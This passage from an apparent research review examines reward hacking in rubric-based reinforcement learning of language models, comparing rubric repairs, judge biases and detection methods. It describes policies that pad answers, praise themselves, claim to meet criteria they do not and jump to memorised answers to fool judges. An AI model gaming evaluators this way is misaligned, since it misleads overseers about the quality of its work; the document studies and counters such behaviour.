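Mahmoud and colleagues say the weaker effect is consistent with HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, in which absence criteria carry 22.5 per cent of the weight. But the balance of the rubrics cannot explain why the judges without a rubric were less critical, because they were not given the HealthBench criteria and the policy had not trained on them. A more likely reason is that the answers grew less, becoming 1.7 times as long on HealthBench questions, compared with 2.8 times on the RubricHub medical prompts.

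HealthBench scores also rose during most of the strong-judge run, even as the panel without a rubric came to prefer the untrained model. About three quarters of the weight in HealthBench's rubrics is on presence criteria, so the benchmark can help detect a judge that gives false credit but may not capture many of the problems caused by saying too much. Experts checked only the panel's verdicts on individual criteria. A blind comparison of whole answers by clinicians would test the preference for the untrained model more directly.

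## Rewriting the rubric: four repairs compared

Ryu and colleagues found that giving absence criteria more weight, or adding two general ones, did little to improve the medical answers they tested. Researchers have also tried four larger changes: grouping criteria so that meeting easy ones no longer makes up for failing hard ones, hiding part of the rubric at each training step, searching before training for bad answers that pass the rubric, and writing new criteria during training. The four differ most in whether they can add a requirement that the original rubric lacks.

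### Grouping criteria so that easy ones stop paying

A weighted sum gives the same reward for a criterion however hard it is to meet. In an example from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a correct triage decision (how urgently the patient needs care) adds as much to the reward as a reminder to drink fluids. A small model often lacks the clinical reasoning for triage but can easily include the reminder, so meeting easy criteria is the rational way to raise its expected reward. One policy trained on such a sum answered "My baby has a fever" with 10,900 characters. The answer failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which requires that the referral not be buried in text.

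The study's repair, ProRubric, changes how the criteria combine. Before training, a language model sorts the criteria for a prompt into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation, such as ruling out emergencies, choosing tests and deciding where the patient should go next. An answer earns a group's combined weight only if it meets every criterion in that group. This gates the reward within each group, but the total reward is still the sum across groups.

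Suppose a rubric has nine equally weighted criteria, and one group of three contains the triage decision, the fluids reminder and a third criterion. The policy meets them independently, with probabilities of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9. Under the plain sum, raising any of these probabilities by 0.1 adds 0.1 ÷ 9, or 0.011, to the expected reward. Under grouping, the same improvement adds 0.027 for triage and only 0.003 for the reminder, because the reminder earns reward only when the triage decision is also right.

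Grouping cannot penalise a fault that no criterion mentions. ProRubric therefore rewrites each group as a short description ending in a failure clause, a condition such as delaying urgent care that cancels the group's credit whatever else the answer contains. The study's edits to answers for 300 clinical cases, described earlier for the weighted sum, show how this changes the incentives. The figures are in points out of 100.

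| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | Same criteria, grouped | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |
| Name an item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Add a needless, risky test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

The paraphrase keeps the meaning, so a change of about one point is probably noise. Grouping alone removed the reward for naming an item, and the failure clauses penalised the needless test. But ProRubric deducts only 2.2 points for deleting the most important recommendation and adds 2.2 for naming an item, so a policy could still make up for the deletion by naming an item.

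The next table adds the other rewards to the earlier Qwen3-4B results. Doubao-mini was the training judge, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored the answers. In the last two rows, every rubric also includes one fixed criterion, that the answer must address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking.

| Reward during training | Physicians' criteria | HealthBench | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
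| No reinforcement learning | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| One mark for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 | 10,600 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| Weighted sum, fixed criterion added | 34.2 | 33.7 | 10,600 |
| ProRubric, fixed criterion added | 43.1 | 35.3 | 9,200 |

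In medicine, ProRubric recovered 10.8 of the 28.1 points that the weighted sum had lost on the physicians' criteria. But a single mark for the whole list did just as well without rewriting, and the 2.3 points from the failure clauses are no larger than the variation between training runs. Rewriting mattered more in science, where ProRubric recovered 7.5 points on a separate measure of how focused and suitable the answers were. Methods that kept the criteria separate or ungrouped, or grouped them word for word, recovered at most 3.2.

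The fixed criterion raised the weighted sum's score by 8.2 points, almost as much as grouping did, even though easy criteria could still make up for hard ones. Part of the damage therefore came from leaving this criterion out of the rubric. The study does not count it as part of ProRubric, because it resembles what the physicians' criteria check. The criterion helped far more than the general criteria that Ryu and colleagues added, possibly because it carried as much weight as an average ProRubric group.

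ProRubric still rewards adding material, since an answer can earn credit in one group while failing another. A KL penalty limited the resulting growth in answer length. With a penalty coefficient of 0.01, ProRubric scored 48.0 on the physicians' criteria with answers of 4,900 characters, but its HealthBench score fell to 30.5. With the same penalty, the weighted sum scored only 27.9 on the physicians' criteria.

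Ordinary fine-tuning on good answers did better still, scoring 66.3 on the physicians' criteria with about the same HealthBench score as ProRubric. The answers came from RubricHub, whose developers chose each one as the best of six by rubric score. However, the model's score on MedQA, a test of medical exam questions, fell from 65.2 to 59.5. Selecting finished answers by rubric still did much less harm than optimising against the rubric, as was also true of best-of-N selection in video editing.

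### Hiding part of the rubric at each step

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, keep the rubric as written, but at each training step they randomly remove a fraction of a prompt's criteria, always leaving at least three, and compute the reward from the rest. They score all rollouts for a prompt on the same subset, because otherwise a rollout could beat the others just by being scored on easier criteria.

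They first measured how far an ordinary rubric run goes wrong. Every 20 steps, the training judge, GPT-4o-mini, and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the same answers on benchmarks that come with their own rubrics. In the medical run with Qwen3-8B, Claude's score on HealthBench-Hard peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising and reached 72 per cent. The gap between the judges grew from 29 to 44 points.

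The science run did worse. Claude's score on ResearchQA, a set of research questions with rubrics, fell from 67.5 per cent to about 46 per cent by step 600. Late in training, the answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer reached the length limit.

| Qwen3-8B, scored by Claude | Medicine: best | Medicine: steps 400–600 | Science: best | Science: steps 400–600 |
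|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rubric | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% of criteria dropped | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% of criteria dropped | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not prevent it. Even with half the criteria dropped, the science score ended near 53 per cent. Stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have produced a much better model. Finding that peak takes regular checks by a judge that costs about 20 times as much per token, whereas dropout needs no extra judge calls.

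The medical benefit is also uncertain. The largest medical gain was 3.0 points, when a 4-billion-parameter model scored 26.2 with half the criteria dropped and 23.2 with the full rubric. A repeat of that dropout run scored 23.1. The science gains were larger at 8 billion parameters and appeared at all three model sizes, but each science result comes from a single run.

Averaged over all subsets, dropout shrinks every rollout's lead over its group by the same proportion, so it does not change which rollouts the reward favours. It does make some leads less reliable. If a rollout is ahead of the group average by dₖ on criterion k, which has weight wₖ, and training drops a fraction f of the criteria, then its total lead varies with

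variance = f × (1 − f) × Σ wₖ² × dₖ²

Suppose all weights are 1 and two rollouts are each ahead by 1 point, one on a single criterion and the other by 0.25 on each of four. When half the criteria are dropped at random, both are ahead by 0.5 on average, but the standard deviation is 0.5 for the first and 0.25 for the second, so training gets a steadier signal from the broad improvement. Yang, Guo and colleagues offer this as an intuition for why dropout helps, but have not shown that it is the reason.

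Near-duplicate criteria weaken the effect of dropout. One rubric in the data, for a question about the usual age range for an elbow injury in children, has one criterion for explaining the role of loose ligaments and another for including the exact phrase "ligament laxity". If three criteria reward the same thing and each is dropped independently with a 50 per cent chance, all three disappear only 12.5 per cent of the time. Grouping similar criteria and dropping them together raises this to 50 per cent. In training, grouped dropout scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than independent dropout.

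Neither version can supply a missing criterion, because both use only subsets of the existing rubric. In the earlier sodium bicarbonate example, an answer with an invented drug interaction would get the same score at every step as an accurate but otherwise identical answer, whichever criteria counted.

### Which missing distinctions matter most

A developer who adds criteria must choose which differences between answers to capture. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that the most important difference is between excellent answers and good ones. As in the image-generator example, an answer's probability under a KL penalty grows exponentially with its reward, so training concentrates on the answers with the highest rewards.

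Suppose an answer's quality is its percentile among the starting model's answers, from 0 to 1, and the reward equals its quality. With β at 0.1, the trained policy takes 63 per cent of its answers from the top tenth and 0.7 per cent from the bottom half, and the average quality of all its answers is 0.900. If the reward ranked the bottom half in reverse order, the average would fall only to 0.898. Reversing the top half instead would lower the average to 0.595, even though the policy would be just as far from the starting model in KL divergence.

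This model assumes that equally good answers get equal rewards, and a shortcut breaks that assumption. The conclusion still partly holds because the exponential depends on the reward an answer receives. Errors matter most among the answers the rubric scores highest, which can include both bad answers it fails to catch and excellent ones it fails to distinguish.

Zhang and colleagues worked on telling excellent answers apart. GPT-4.1 wrote a rubric for each prompt, examined the rubric's two highest-scoring answers, and added or refined criteria to capture the difference between them. They repeated this step with new top pairs, then trained Qwen3-8B-Base on the resulting rubrics. GPT-4.1 compared the trained model's answers with those of Qwen3-8B, which was already post-trained. The table gives their results for health questions.

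| Rubric used in training | Wins against Qwen3-8B | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Written from the prompt alone | 21.7% | 0.300 |
| Refined on one pair of good answers | 22.4% | 0.291 |
| Refined on one pair of excellent answers | 26.5% | 0.316 |
| Four pairs of excellent answers | 31.4% | 0.335 |
| Four pairs from a wider range of models | 34.4% | 0.351 |

Comparing the second and third rows gives the cleanest test of the theory, because only the quality of the answers differs. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote the good answers and Gemini 2.5 Pro the excellent ones. The later rows also use more comparisons, so their gains may come partly from more chances to improve the rubric. Zhang and colleagues deliberately used GPT-4.1 both to write the rubrics and to choose the winners, so that differences between two models' judgments would not affect the result, but this makes HealthBench the more independent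 measure.

### Attacking the rubric before training

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents RubricArmor, a method that looks for bad answers that get full marks. In one example, about the capital of France, the generated rubric checks only the name of the city, so an answer that names Paris but places it in Asia passes.

In each round, a language model, the attacker, writes a seriously flawed answer meant to satisfy every current criterion. If a separate verifier gives the answer full marks, a quality judge that cannot see the rubric checks whether the flaw is real and serious. A repair model then revises the rubric. The revision stands only if the flawed answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewer confirms that the valid criteria remain intact. The process ends after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted revision.

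Yang, Zhang and colleagues measured rubric quality on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. They counted how often the rubric scored that answer higher, with a tie counting as half. Accuracy was 70.1 per cent for rubrics written directly from the prompt, 74.0 per cent for the *Chasing the Tail* method and 77.1 per cent for RubricArmor.

Writing the flawed answer was essential. When the attacker only described possible flaws, accuracy was 71.7 per cent, and on one test set it fell below that of the original rubrics. A model can easily imagine a flaw that leads it to penalise valid answers, but if the attacker writes an actual answer, the other models can check the claim. When the attacker wrote passing answers without trying to make them bad, accuracy was 72.8 per cent. Longer rubrics do not explain the improvement, since on one benchmark the average number of criteria rose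 only from 4.36 to 4.66.

The rubrics also helped in reinforcement learning. Yang, Zhang and colleagues trained three small models on 2,000 real user prompts, and RubricArmor gave the best result on 13 of 15 measures. On AlpacaEval 2.0, Qwen2.5-7B beat a reference model in 40.0 per cent of comparisons when trained with the *Chasing the Tail* rubrics and in 39.6 per cent when trained with RubricArmor. After a correction for answer length, RubricArmor led by 33.6 to 31.9 per cent.

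In many comparisons, RubricArmor beats the next-best method by only a point or two. Each run used batches of 128 prompts and made three passes through the data, which gives about 47 updates. The ordinary runs in the Rubric Dropout study began to deteriorate only after about 200 steps, so the RubricArmor runs may have ended before a late shortcut could appear. The evidence that RubricArmor reduces reward hacking is therefore indirect.

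The search also misses some faults. By default, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite acts as attacker, quality judge, repairer and reviewer, so the repairs don't cover faults that this model fails to detect. An attack also counts only if it satisfies every criterion, which excludes answers that fail the decisive criterion but make up the points on easy ones. The medical results suggest that training rewards many such answers.

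### Adding criteria as the policy changes

OnlineRubrics, the method in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, uses the outputs produced during training to find gaps in the rubric. At each step, the current policy and a control policy each generate eight answers to the same prompt. OpenAI's o3-mini compares the answers in pairs, identifies differences that the rubric does not cover and turns the useful ones into weighted criteria. Merging duplicates leaves about eight new criteria, which are added to the original rubric for that step only.

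Some faults are hard to predict before they appear in outputs. The paper cites an earlier project in which policies learned to praise their own answers, with lines such as "The following advice is the most relevant", and judges often accepted the claim. A general criterion for relevance would reward this self-praise. Comparing an answer that contains it with a plain one can reveal the problem and lead to a criterion against it.

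The paper also gives a mathematical reason for adding criteria. If the true reward is a weighted sum over all the criteria that matter, the error in the training gradient is at most

(a factor that depends on the policy) × (sizes of the weights of the missing criteria)

If two missing criteria have weights of 4 and 3, finding the one with weight 4 lowers the second factor in the error bound from 7 to 3. The bound is only an upper limit, so the actual error need not fall in the same proportion. The reduction also assumes that the designers would want the new criterion and that its weight is right.

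In the experiments, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained on about 1,500 general prompts and 1,900 expert ones, all with human-written rubrics. Adding criteria during training improved results by up to 8 per cent over using those rubrics alone. The gains appeared on held-out prompts and public benchmarks, including GPQA-Diamond.

Comparing two answers cannot reveal a fault they share. The control policy can be either the starting model or the policy from the previous step, and the starting model should be better at exposing a shortcut that has already taken over. In the paper's experiments, however, the previous policy worked about as well, if not better. This suggests that much of the benefit came from finding useful qualities the rubric had missed, and less from catching gradual drift. The extraction prompt also calls for only positive weights, so unless o3-mini phrases faults as things to avoid,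 the new criteria could increase the existing emphasis on what an answer contains.

*DR Tulu* (2025) applies evolving rubrics to deep research, in which a model searches the web and must support each non-trivial claim with a retrieved source. A fixed rubric is especially limiting for this task because its writer cannot know what the model will find.

### Coverage, cost and independent evaluation

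The table compares what each repair can find, what it adds to the cost of training and which models judged the answers.

| Repair | Omissions it can find | Added cost | Training judge | Main evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRubric | Faults that a model anticipates when it writes the failure clauses | One rewriting pass per prompt, before training | Doubao-mini | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
| Rubric Dropout | None | No extra model calls | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
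| RubricArmor | Serious flaws that an attacker can fit into an answer with full marks | Up to seven rounds of model calls per prompt, before training | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1 |
| OnlineRubrics | Differences between answers that the policies actually write | Eight comparisons per prompt at every visit, plus merging | GPT-4.1-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro |

OnlineRubrics is likely to need the most computation over a long run. Three passes through its two training sets require about 81,000 comparisons, and the number grows with further training. RubricArmor's computation does not grow with the length of training, and developers can reuse its rubrics. For more than half of its prompts, the process stopped early, after three rounds without an accepted revision. Those rubrics may have had no serious gaps left, or the attacker may have missed some.

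A different evaluator helps to detect a policy that has learned one judge's errors, but detecting an omission in the training rubric also requires criteria that the rubric lacks. The Rubric Dropout study addressed both problems by using judges from two companies and benchmark rubrics that shared no criteria with the training rubrics. However, it did not compare whole answers without a rubric, so a fault that the benchmark rubrics also omitted would not affect its scores. RubricArmor's evaluation included such comparisons, but GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini belong to the same family and may share preferences.

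For OnlineRubrics, Gemini scored held-out answers against the original human-written rubrics, so the method got no direct credit for meeting criteria it had generated. GPQA-Diamond questions have known answers, so they add a check that does not depend on a judge's judgement.

The model that served as ProRubric's main evaluator also wrote its group descriptions. This overlap probably had little effect, because the score on the physicians' criteria fell only from 39.8 to 38.1 in a matched run where Doubao-lite wrote the descriptions instead. GPT-5.6-luna, which was not used to write the rubrics or train the policies, scored the weighted sum at 14.4, ProRubric at 20.3 and the same criteria grouped without rewriting at 22.4. By these scores, grouping again helped, but ProRubric's rewriting added no further benefit in medicine.

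It also scored the untrained model at 33.7, above all three. In comparisons without a rubric, GPT-5.6-luna chose the untrained model over ProRubric in 80 per cent of the medical pairs it decided, while DeepSeek chose ProRubric in 67 per cent. ProRubric is clearly better than the weighted sum, but these judges' results do not establish whether training with it improved the original model.

RubricArmor could add a missing requirement before training, and grouping could then stop easy criteria from making up for a failure to meet it. None of the four studies trained a policy with both repairs.

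## Model judges: learning what the judge likes

A rewritten rubric still needs a judge to apply it. A model judge can assess qualities that no program can check, such as clarity, but it also has preferences that are not in the rubric. Researchers have found that model judges tend to favour long answers, flattery, particular formats and answers that include praise of their own quality. A policy can raise its reward by meeting the criteria or by catering to these preferences.

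### Quality, bias and noise

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the judge's score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + noise

Noise in the judge's scores varies at random from one marking to the next, so it mostly averages out over many rollouts. Bias is the credit or penalty the judge gives for features that do not make the answer better. One definition of reward hacking is growth in the average bias while average true quality falls or stays level.

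GRPO compares rollouts only with one another, so a bias in the judge does harm only if it favours some rollouts for a prompt over others.

In an ordinary training run, developers see only the total score. They cannot observe true quality directly, and several biases may be growing at once.

### Planting a known bias

To separate the terms, Wang, Hao and colleagues built CHERRL, a training environment with a deliberately biased reward. One judge scores the answer against the rubric, and a second checks only for a chosen feature:

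reward = rubric score + 0.5 × (1 if the feature is present, otherwise 0)

Each run had one of four planted biases. The lexical bias favoured certain words and phrases, such as "empower" or the closing phrase "feel free". The tone bias favoured warm closing remarks, the self-praise bias favoured answers that praised themselves, and the format bias favoured a rigid three-part structure. An answer that deserves 0.5 but has the favoured feature gets 1.0, more than an answer that deserves 0.9 but lacks it.

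In the CHERRL experiments, researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks. Because CHERRL records the rubric score and the bonus separately, they could identify when the hacking began, which they defined as the first step at which the average bonus and the share of top-scoring answers with the feature both pass set thresholds. An average bonus of 0.10, for example, means that a fifth of the answers earned it. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds and used the most common result.

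| Planted bias | Task | Onset (step) | Range over thresholds | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tone | HealthBench | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| Lexical | HealthBench | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| Lexical | VerInstruct | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| Format | VerInstruct | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| Self-praise | HealthBench | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| Self-praise | VerInstruct | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

The other two runs, tone on VerInstruct and format on HealthBench, showed no hacking. Wang, Hao and colleagues suspect that those features were too rare in the policy's answers for training to reinforce them.

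The self-praise bias did the most damage. On HealthBench, the model scored 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without a planted bias. With a planted bias, it scored 44.4 (lexical), 43.2 (tone) and 36.1 (self-praise). Such damage did not always show up on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark that also uses a model judge. The self-praising model trained on VerInstruct scored 10.5 there, slightly above the starting model's 10.3, although its score on an instruction-following test had fallen from 31.7 to 23.7.

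The rubric judge is "clean" only in the sense that it has no planted bias. Two of the researchers marked a sample of answers by hand, and their scores differed from the judge's by an average of 0.095 on a 0-to-1 scale.

### How fast a policy finds and exploits a bias

Wang, Hao and colleagues call how easily training finds a bias its discoverability, and measure it by the onset step. They explain differences in discoverability by how often the feature accompanies good work early in training. The odds ratio in the table divides the odds of the feature among successful answers by its odds among unsuccessful ones. If 5 per cent of successful answers and 9 per cent of unsuccessful ones praised themselves, the ratio would be (0.05 ÷ 0.95) ÷ (0.09 ÷ 0.91), or 0.53. When the ratio is above 1, training for quality also makes the feature more common. When it is below 1, training on the rubric score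 works against the feature's spread.

Within each task, biases with higher odds ratios always had earlier onsets, but there are only three runs per task. Tests with other bonus sizes fit this pattern less well. With a bonus of 0.3, the format bias on VerInstruct had a higher ratio than the lexical bias on HealthBench (0.88 against 0.79), but its onset came much later (step 316 against step 133). The same reversal occurred with a bonus of 1.0. So the paper's claim that biases with lower ratios consistently take longer to find does not hold across tasks.

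The ratio also ignores how common the feature is, which matters because GRPO can reinforce only what the policy already produces. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) tries to predict which of a judge's loopholes a policy will exploit, using how often the policy produces each one and how often the judge accepts it.

Exploitability is how fast the shortcut spreads after onset. In five of the six runs, use of the shortcut rose by at least 40 per cent within 100 steps. The exception was the format bias, which took about 140 steps to go from 20 to 30 per cent of answers regardless of bonus size. This may be partly because the format is hard to produce. When asked directly, Qwen3-4B produced the format 66 per cent of the time, compared with at least 95 per cent for each of the other features.

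Self-praise appeared late and then spread quickly in both runs where it occurred. A developer who stopped either run at step 400 would have seen no sign that the judge was vulnerable to it.

### Detecting the onset from training logs

Outside CHERRL, developers have no separate record of the bias. Wang, Hao and colleagues built a detection agent, a language model with tools for reading logs and running calculations, and gave it only the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores. The agent compares early and late answers, proposes a shortcut, measures how common it is at different training steps and narrows down when it started becoming more common.

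The best version, which used Qwen3.5-plus, detected the hacking in all six runs and was off by an average of 20 steps. Most of the error came from the format run, where it chose step 383 instead of 301, though that estimate was still within the range given by the different thresholds. The same model in Claude Code, a general coding agent, was off by an average of 33 steps. A simpler monitor that read three answers at each of 16 steps, without comparing steps, missed three of the six runs. Comparing steps matters because a single "feel free to ask" looks innocent, and the evidence of hacking is that the phrase becomes more frequent.

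The agent worked from complete logs after training had ended, when the shortcut was most obvious, so a monitor running during training would have less evidence. All six test runs contained hacking, so the results do not show how often the agent would raise a false alarm on a run without it. The agent was also better at identifying when the hacking began than at describing it. In the tone run, its estimate of the start was only seven steps off, but it described the problem as padding with commentary about the answer. A developer who acted on that description might have corrected the wrong preference.

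### Answers that vouch for themselves

Self-praise also emerged in a run where nobody had deliberately rewarded it. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) first fine-tuned a model on answers from a larger model that could see the rubric and was told to maximise the score. They then trained it with GRPO on science questions from RubricHub, with Qwen3-32B judging each criterion only as true or false.

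One prompt asked for a derivation of a Boltzmann distribution, which gives the probabilities of a physical system's states. The policy's answer included statements that it presented the derivation, was at least 7,000 words long and met the rubric criteria. The judge gave it full marks, but gave only 0.648 to another model's answer that contained actual formulas.

By step 600, a search for such claims flagged 75.2 per cent of the policy's answers. Wang, Shi and colleagues had the same judge mark the flagged answers again. They told it to give no credit for claims of correctness alone and to quote supporting text for each content criterion it marked as met. They then removed credit where the quotation was missing, was only a heading or merely asked for an answer.

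| Scoring of the same 4,096 answers | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Original judge prompt | 0.830 |
| Stricter prompt with required quotations | 0.422 |
| After checking the quotations | 0.404 |

About 96 per cent of the fall came from the stricter prompt, before anyone checked the quotations. The judge could therefore tell most of the claims from real content, but the original prompt did not make it do so. The new prompt both added a warning and required the judge to quote, so the scores do not show how much each change contributed.

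At step 600, the original rubric also gave all eight answers full credit in 41.2 per cent of groups, so in those groups it could no longer favour an answer with a derivation over one that merely claimed to have one.

The policy may have learned to claim that it met the requirements from the fine-tuning data, since a model told to maximise its score might well add such claims. But removing that instruction led to a different shortcut in a second run. The policy wrote outlines with instructions to "discuss" or "provide" the required content, and the judge credited them as if the content were there. Stricter marking lowered the mean score from 0.677 to 0.362.

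Wang, Shi and colleagues used the stricter prompt only to mark finished answers, so it is not yet clear what a policy would learn if that prompt supplied its reward. A quotation shows that a statement is in the answer, but not that the statement is true. Criteria about the whole answer, such as conciseness, are also hard to support with a quotation, and a later version of the prompt lets the judge credit them without one.

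It is also unclear how often the stricter prompt would wrongly lower the scores of good answers. The score of a model trained by the paper's preferred method fell only slightly, from 0.894 to 0.889, but the search had flagged just 1.7 per cent of its answers, and the others kept their original scores.

### Training judges to ignore surface features

Other researchers have tried to change the judge itself. Both methods below are meant to stop learned preference models from picking up surface features, such as length and formatting, from the pairs of answers used to train them.

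Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, test for this while the reward model is training. Simple rules produce altered versions of the preferred answer, for example with its headings removed, its repetitions cut or its confident tone neutralised. The reward model scores these too, and the method measures how much its preference changes:

sensitivity = average change in the score gap + (penalty × share of altered versions that lose to the rejected answer)

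weight of the pair = the larger of 0.1 and (1 − sensitivity)

Suppose the preferred answer leads by 0.8, and removing its headings cuts the lead to 0.3. The sensitivity is the difference, 0.5, so the pair counts half as much in that training step. The method recalculates the weights throughout training because the model comes to rely on different features. Updating the weights this way raised accuracy from 69.0 to 73.1 per cent on RM-Bench, a test of whether reward models prefer the better of two answers, whereas calculating them once before training lowered it to 66.4 per cent.

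Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, start from a list of features, including length, variety of vocabulary and sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user). Their method, PRISM, changes the training objective to penalise any correlation between the reward and a listed feature. It also requires a slightly larger score gap when the two answers have similar features, since those features cannot explain why people preferred one of them.

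The table shows the percentage of pairs that each model ranked correctly. The Hard part of RM-Bench contains pairs in which style tends to favour the worse answer. The Llama results use Llama 3 for RewardBench, another preference test, and Llama 3.1 for RM-Bench.

| Reward model | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RM-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary training | 83.2 | 69.0 | 41.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, DynaCF | 85.5 | 73.1 | 50.0 |
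| Qwen3-8B, ordinary training | 86.9 | 72.2 | 49.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, DynaCF | 87.5 | 74.2 | 54.4 |
| Llama 8B, ordinary training | 84.7 | – | – |
| Llama 8B, PRISM | 87.8 | 71.0 | 46.9 |

Both methods improved on ordinary training, but the Hard scores are still poor. Random choice would give 50 per cent, so DynaCF only brought the smaller Qwen model up to chance, and PRISM stayed below chance. Ye and colleagues report that PRISM's scores have almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy, but PRISM's listed features do not include formatting, which may be one reason it still fails on so many hard pairs.

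The list also includes creativity and helpfulness. If the penalty applies to every listed feature, as the formula implies, it pushes the reward away from qualities that users want. Length has a similar problem, since a difficult question may need a long answer. DynaCF partly avoids this problem by testing whether a preference stays the same when the style changes, but the quality of the test depends on its editing rules.

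Neither study used its reward model for reinforcement learning with a method such as GRPO. Liu, Miao and colleagues did not train a policy. Ye and colleagues used PRISM to pick the best of eight answers and to label pairs for DPO, and reported higher win rates without excessively long answers. Both uses put less optimisation pressure on the reward model than hundreds of GRPO updates, each of which can move the policy towards any remaining bias.

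### A stronger judge, a second judge or required evidence

In the medical and science runs of Mahmoud and colleagues, the stronger training judge gave much less false credit than the weaker one. But a policy can still learn to mislead a judge more capable than itself. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that judges that reason before scoring train better policies than judges that do not. With enough training, however, a policy as small as Llama-3.1-8B learned patterns that misled GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4.1.

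Adding a second judge helps only if the two have different weaknesses. Even then, if a shortcut earns a bonus of 1.0 from one judge and nothing from the other, averaging their scores leaves a bonus of 0.5, which the policy can still exploit. In CHERRL's lexical run on HealthBench, halving the bonus from 1.0 to 0.5 only delayed the onset from step 70 to step 91. *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) found that a plain average of several judges did no better than the best single judge. Giving more weight to confident judges and leaving out rollouts on which the judges strongly disagreed beat each individual judge on both HealthBench and GPQA-Diamond. Leaving out disputed rollouts removes the reward for a shortcut that works on only some of the judges, but not for one that works on all of them.

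Developers often choose the second judge from another model family, partly in case a judge is too lenient towards models from its own family. *BAITBENCH* (2026) found little sign of such leniency when Claude and GPT judges decided whether AI agents had cheated on machine-learning tasks. The estimated effects were −0.8 and +2.5 percentage points, and neither was clearly different from zero. Judges from different families may still both favour long answers or confident claims, because they were trained on similar text and similar human preferences.

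Requiring the judge to quote evidence from the answer produced the largest measured change, roughly halving the mean score with the same judge. The labelling process for the FIRM image-editing judge similarly lists the differences between two pictures before marking them. Requiring quotations should work best when a judge would otherwise give credit for content that isn't in the answer, as in many of the errors that Mahmoud and colleagues found. It would do little about long answers full of accurate but unnecessary material, since the judge can quote every sentence.

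No study has compared the three safeguards in the same training run. On present evidence, required quotations are the cheapest first step for rubrics that ask for specific content, and a stronger judge is worth its cost where the decisions need expertise. A second judge may be most useful outside the reward, as in the checks that Yang, Guo and colleagues ran every 20 steps. A fixed difference in strictness cannot widen the gap between the two judges' scores, so a widening gap is a sign that the policy is learning the training judge's preferences. If the second judge also supplied rewards, the policy could learn that judge's preferences too, and the gap would no longer be a reliable warning.

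## Mathematics and grading: right answers reached the wrong way

A policy can learn a model judge's preferences. In mathematics, developers can avoid this problem by rewarding a correct final answer instead. But a solution that goes wrong halfway and still ends with the right number then gets the same reward as a complete derivation.

In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Yuan, Mang and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B-Base, with such a reward and examined how it reached its answers. Some solutions contained what they call a miracle step, a jump to the correct answer from working that does not lead to it.

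### A jump from −827 to 73

One of their examples uses the numbers of a counting problem from AIME 2024, an American mathematics contest. Each of 900 people owns at least one of four items, and the numbers of owners of each item add up to 2,024. Of these people, 437 own exactly two items and 234 own exactly three. The question is how many own all four.

The lists count a person with two things once too often, a person with three things twice too often, and a person with four things three times too often. If x people own all four, then

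2,024 − 437 − 2 × 234 − 3x = 900

and x is 73. The flawed solution had 3,600 on the right-hand side, which gives x = −827, an impossible number of people. The next line gave the answer as 73.

A reward based on the final answer is 1 for this solution and 0 for one that makes the same mistake but reports −827. Training therefore makes the jump more likely and penalises the solution that followed its own equation.

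To find out where such answers come from, Yuan and colleagues made the model answer without any working and collected its 64 most probable attempts. These included the right answer for 33 to 73 per cent of problems, depending on the benchmark. They included it for 83 per cent of problems with miracle steps and 63 per cent of those with other kinds of flawed solution. The model may have memorised some answers during its original training, but with 64 attempts it could also have reached some by informed guessing. Yuan and colleagues describe the link with memorisation as only a correlation.

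### How people checked the solutions

The first check covered 170 questions from four benchmarks, with four solutions to each. Gemini 2.5 Pro generated an initial list of faults that solutions can contain and still reach the right answer. Four annotators with training in advanced mathematics then examined the solutions, classified the flawed ones and described any faults missing from the list. They discarded five questions, mostly because they could not judge them confidently.

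| Fault | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected precondition | Dividing by x without checking that x is not zero | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Overgeneralisation | Testing n = 1, 2 and 3, then claiming the rule for every n | 21 |
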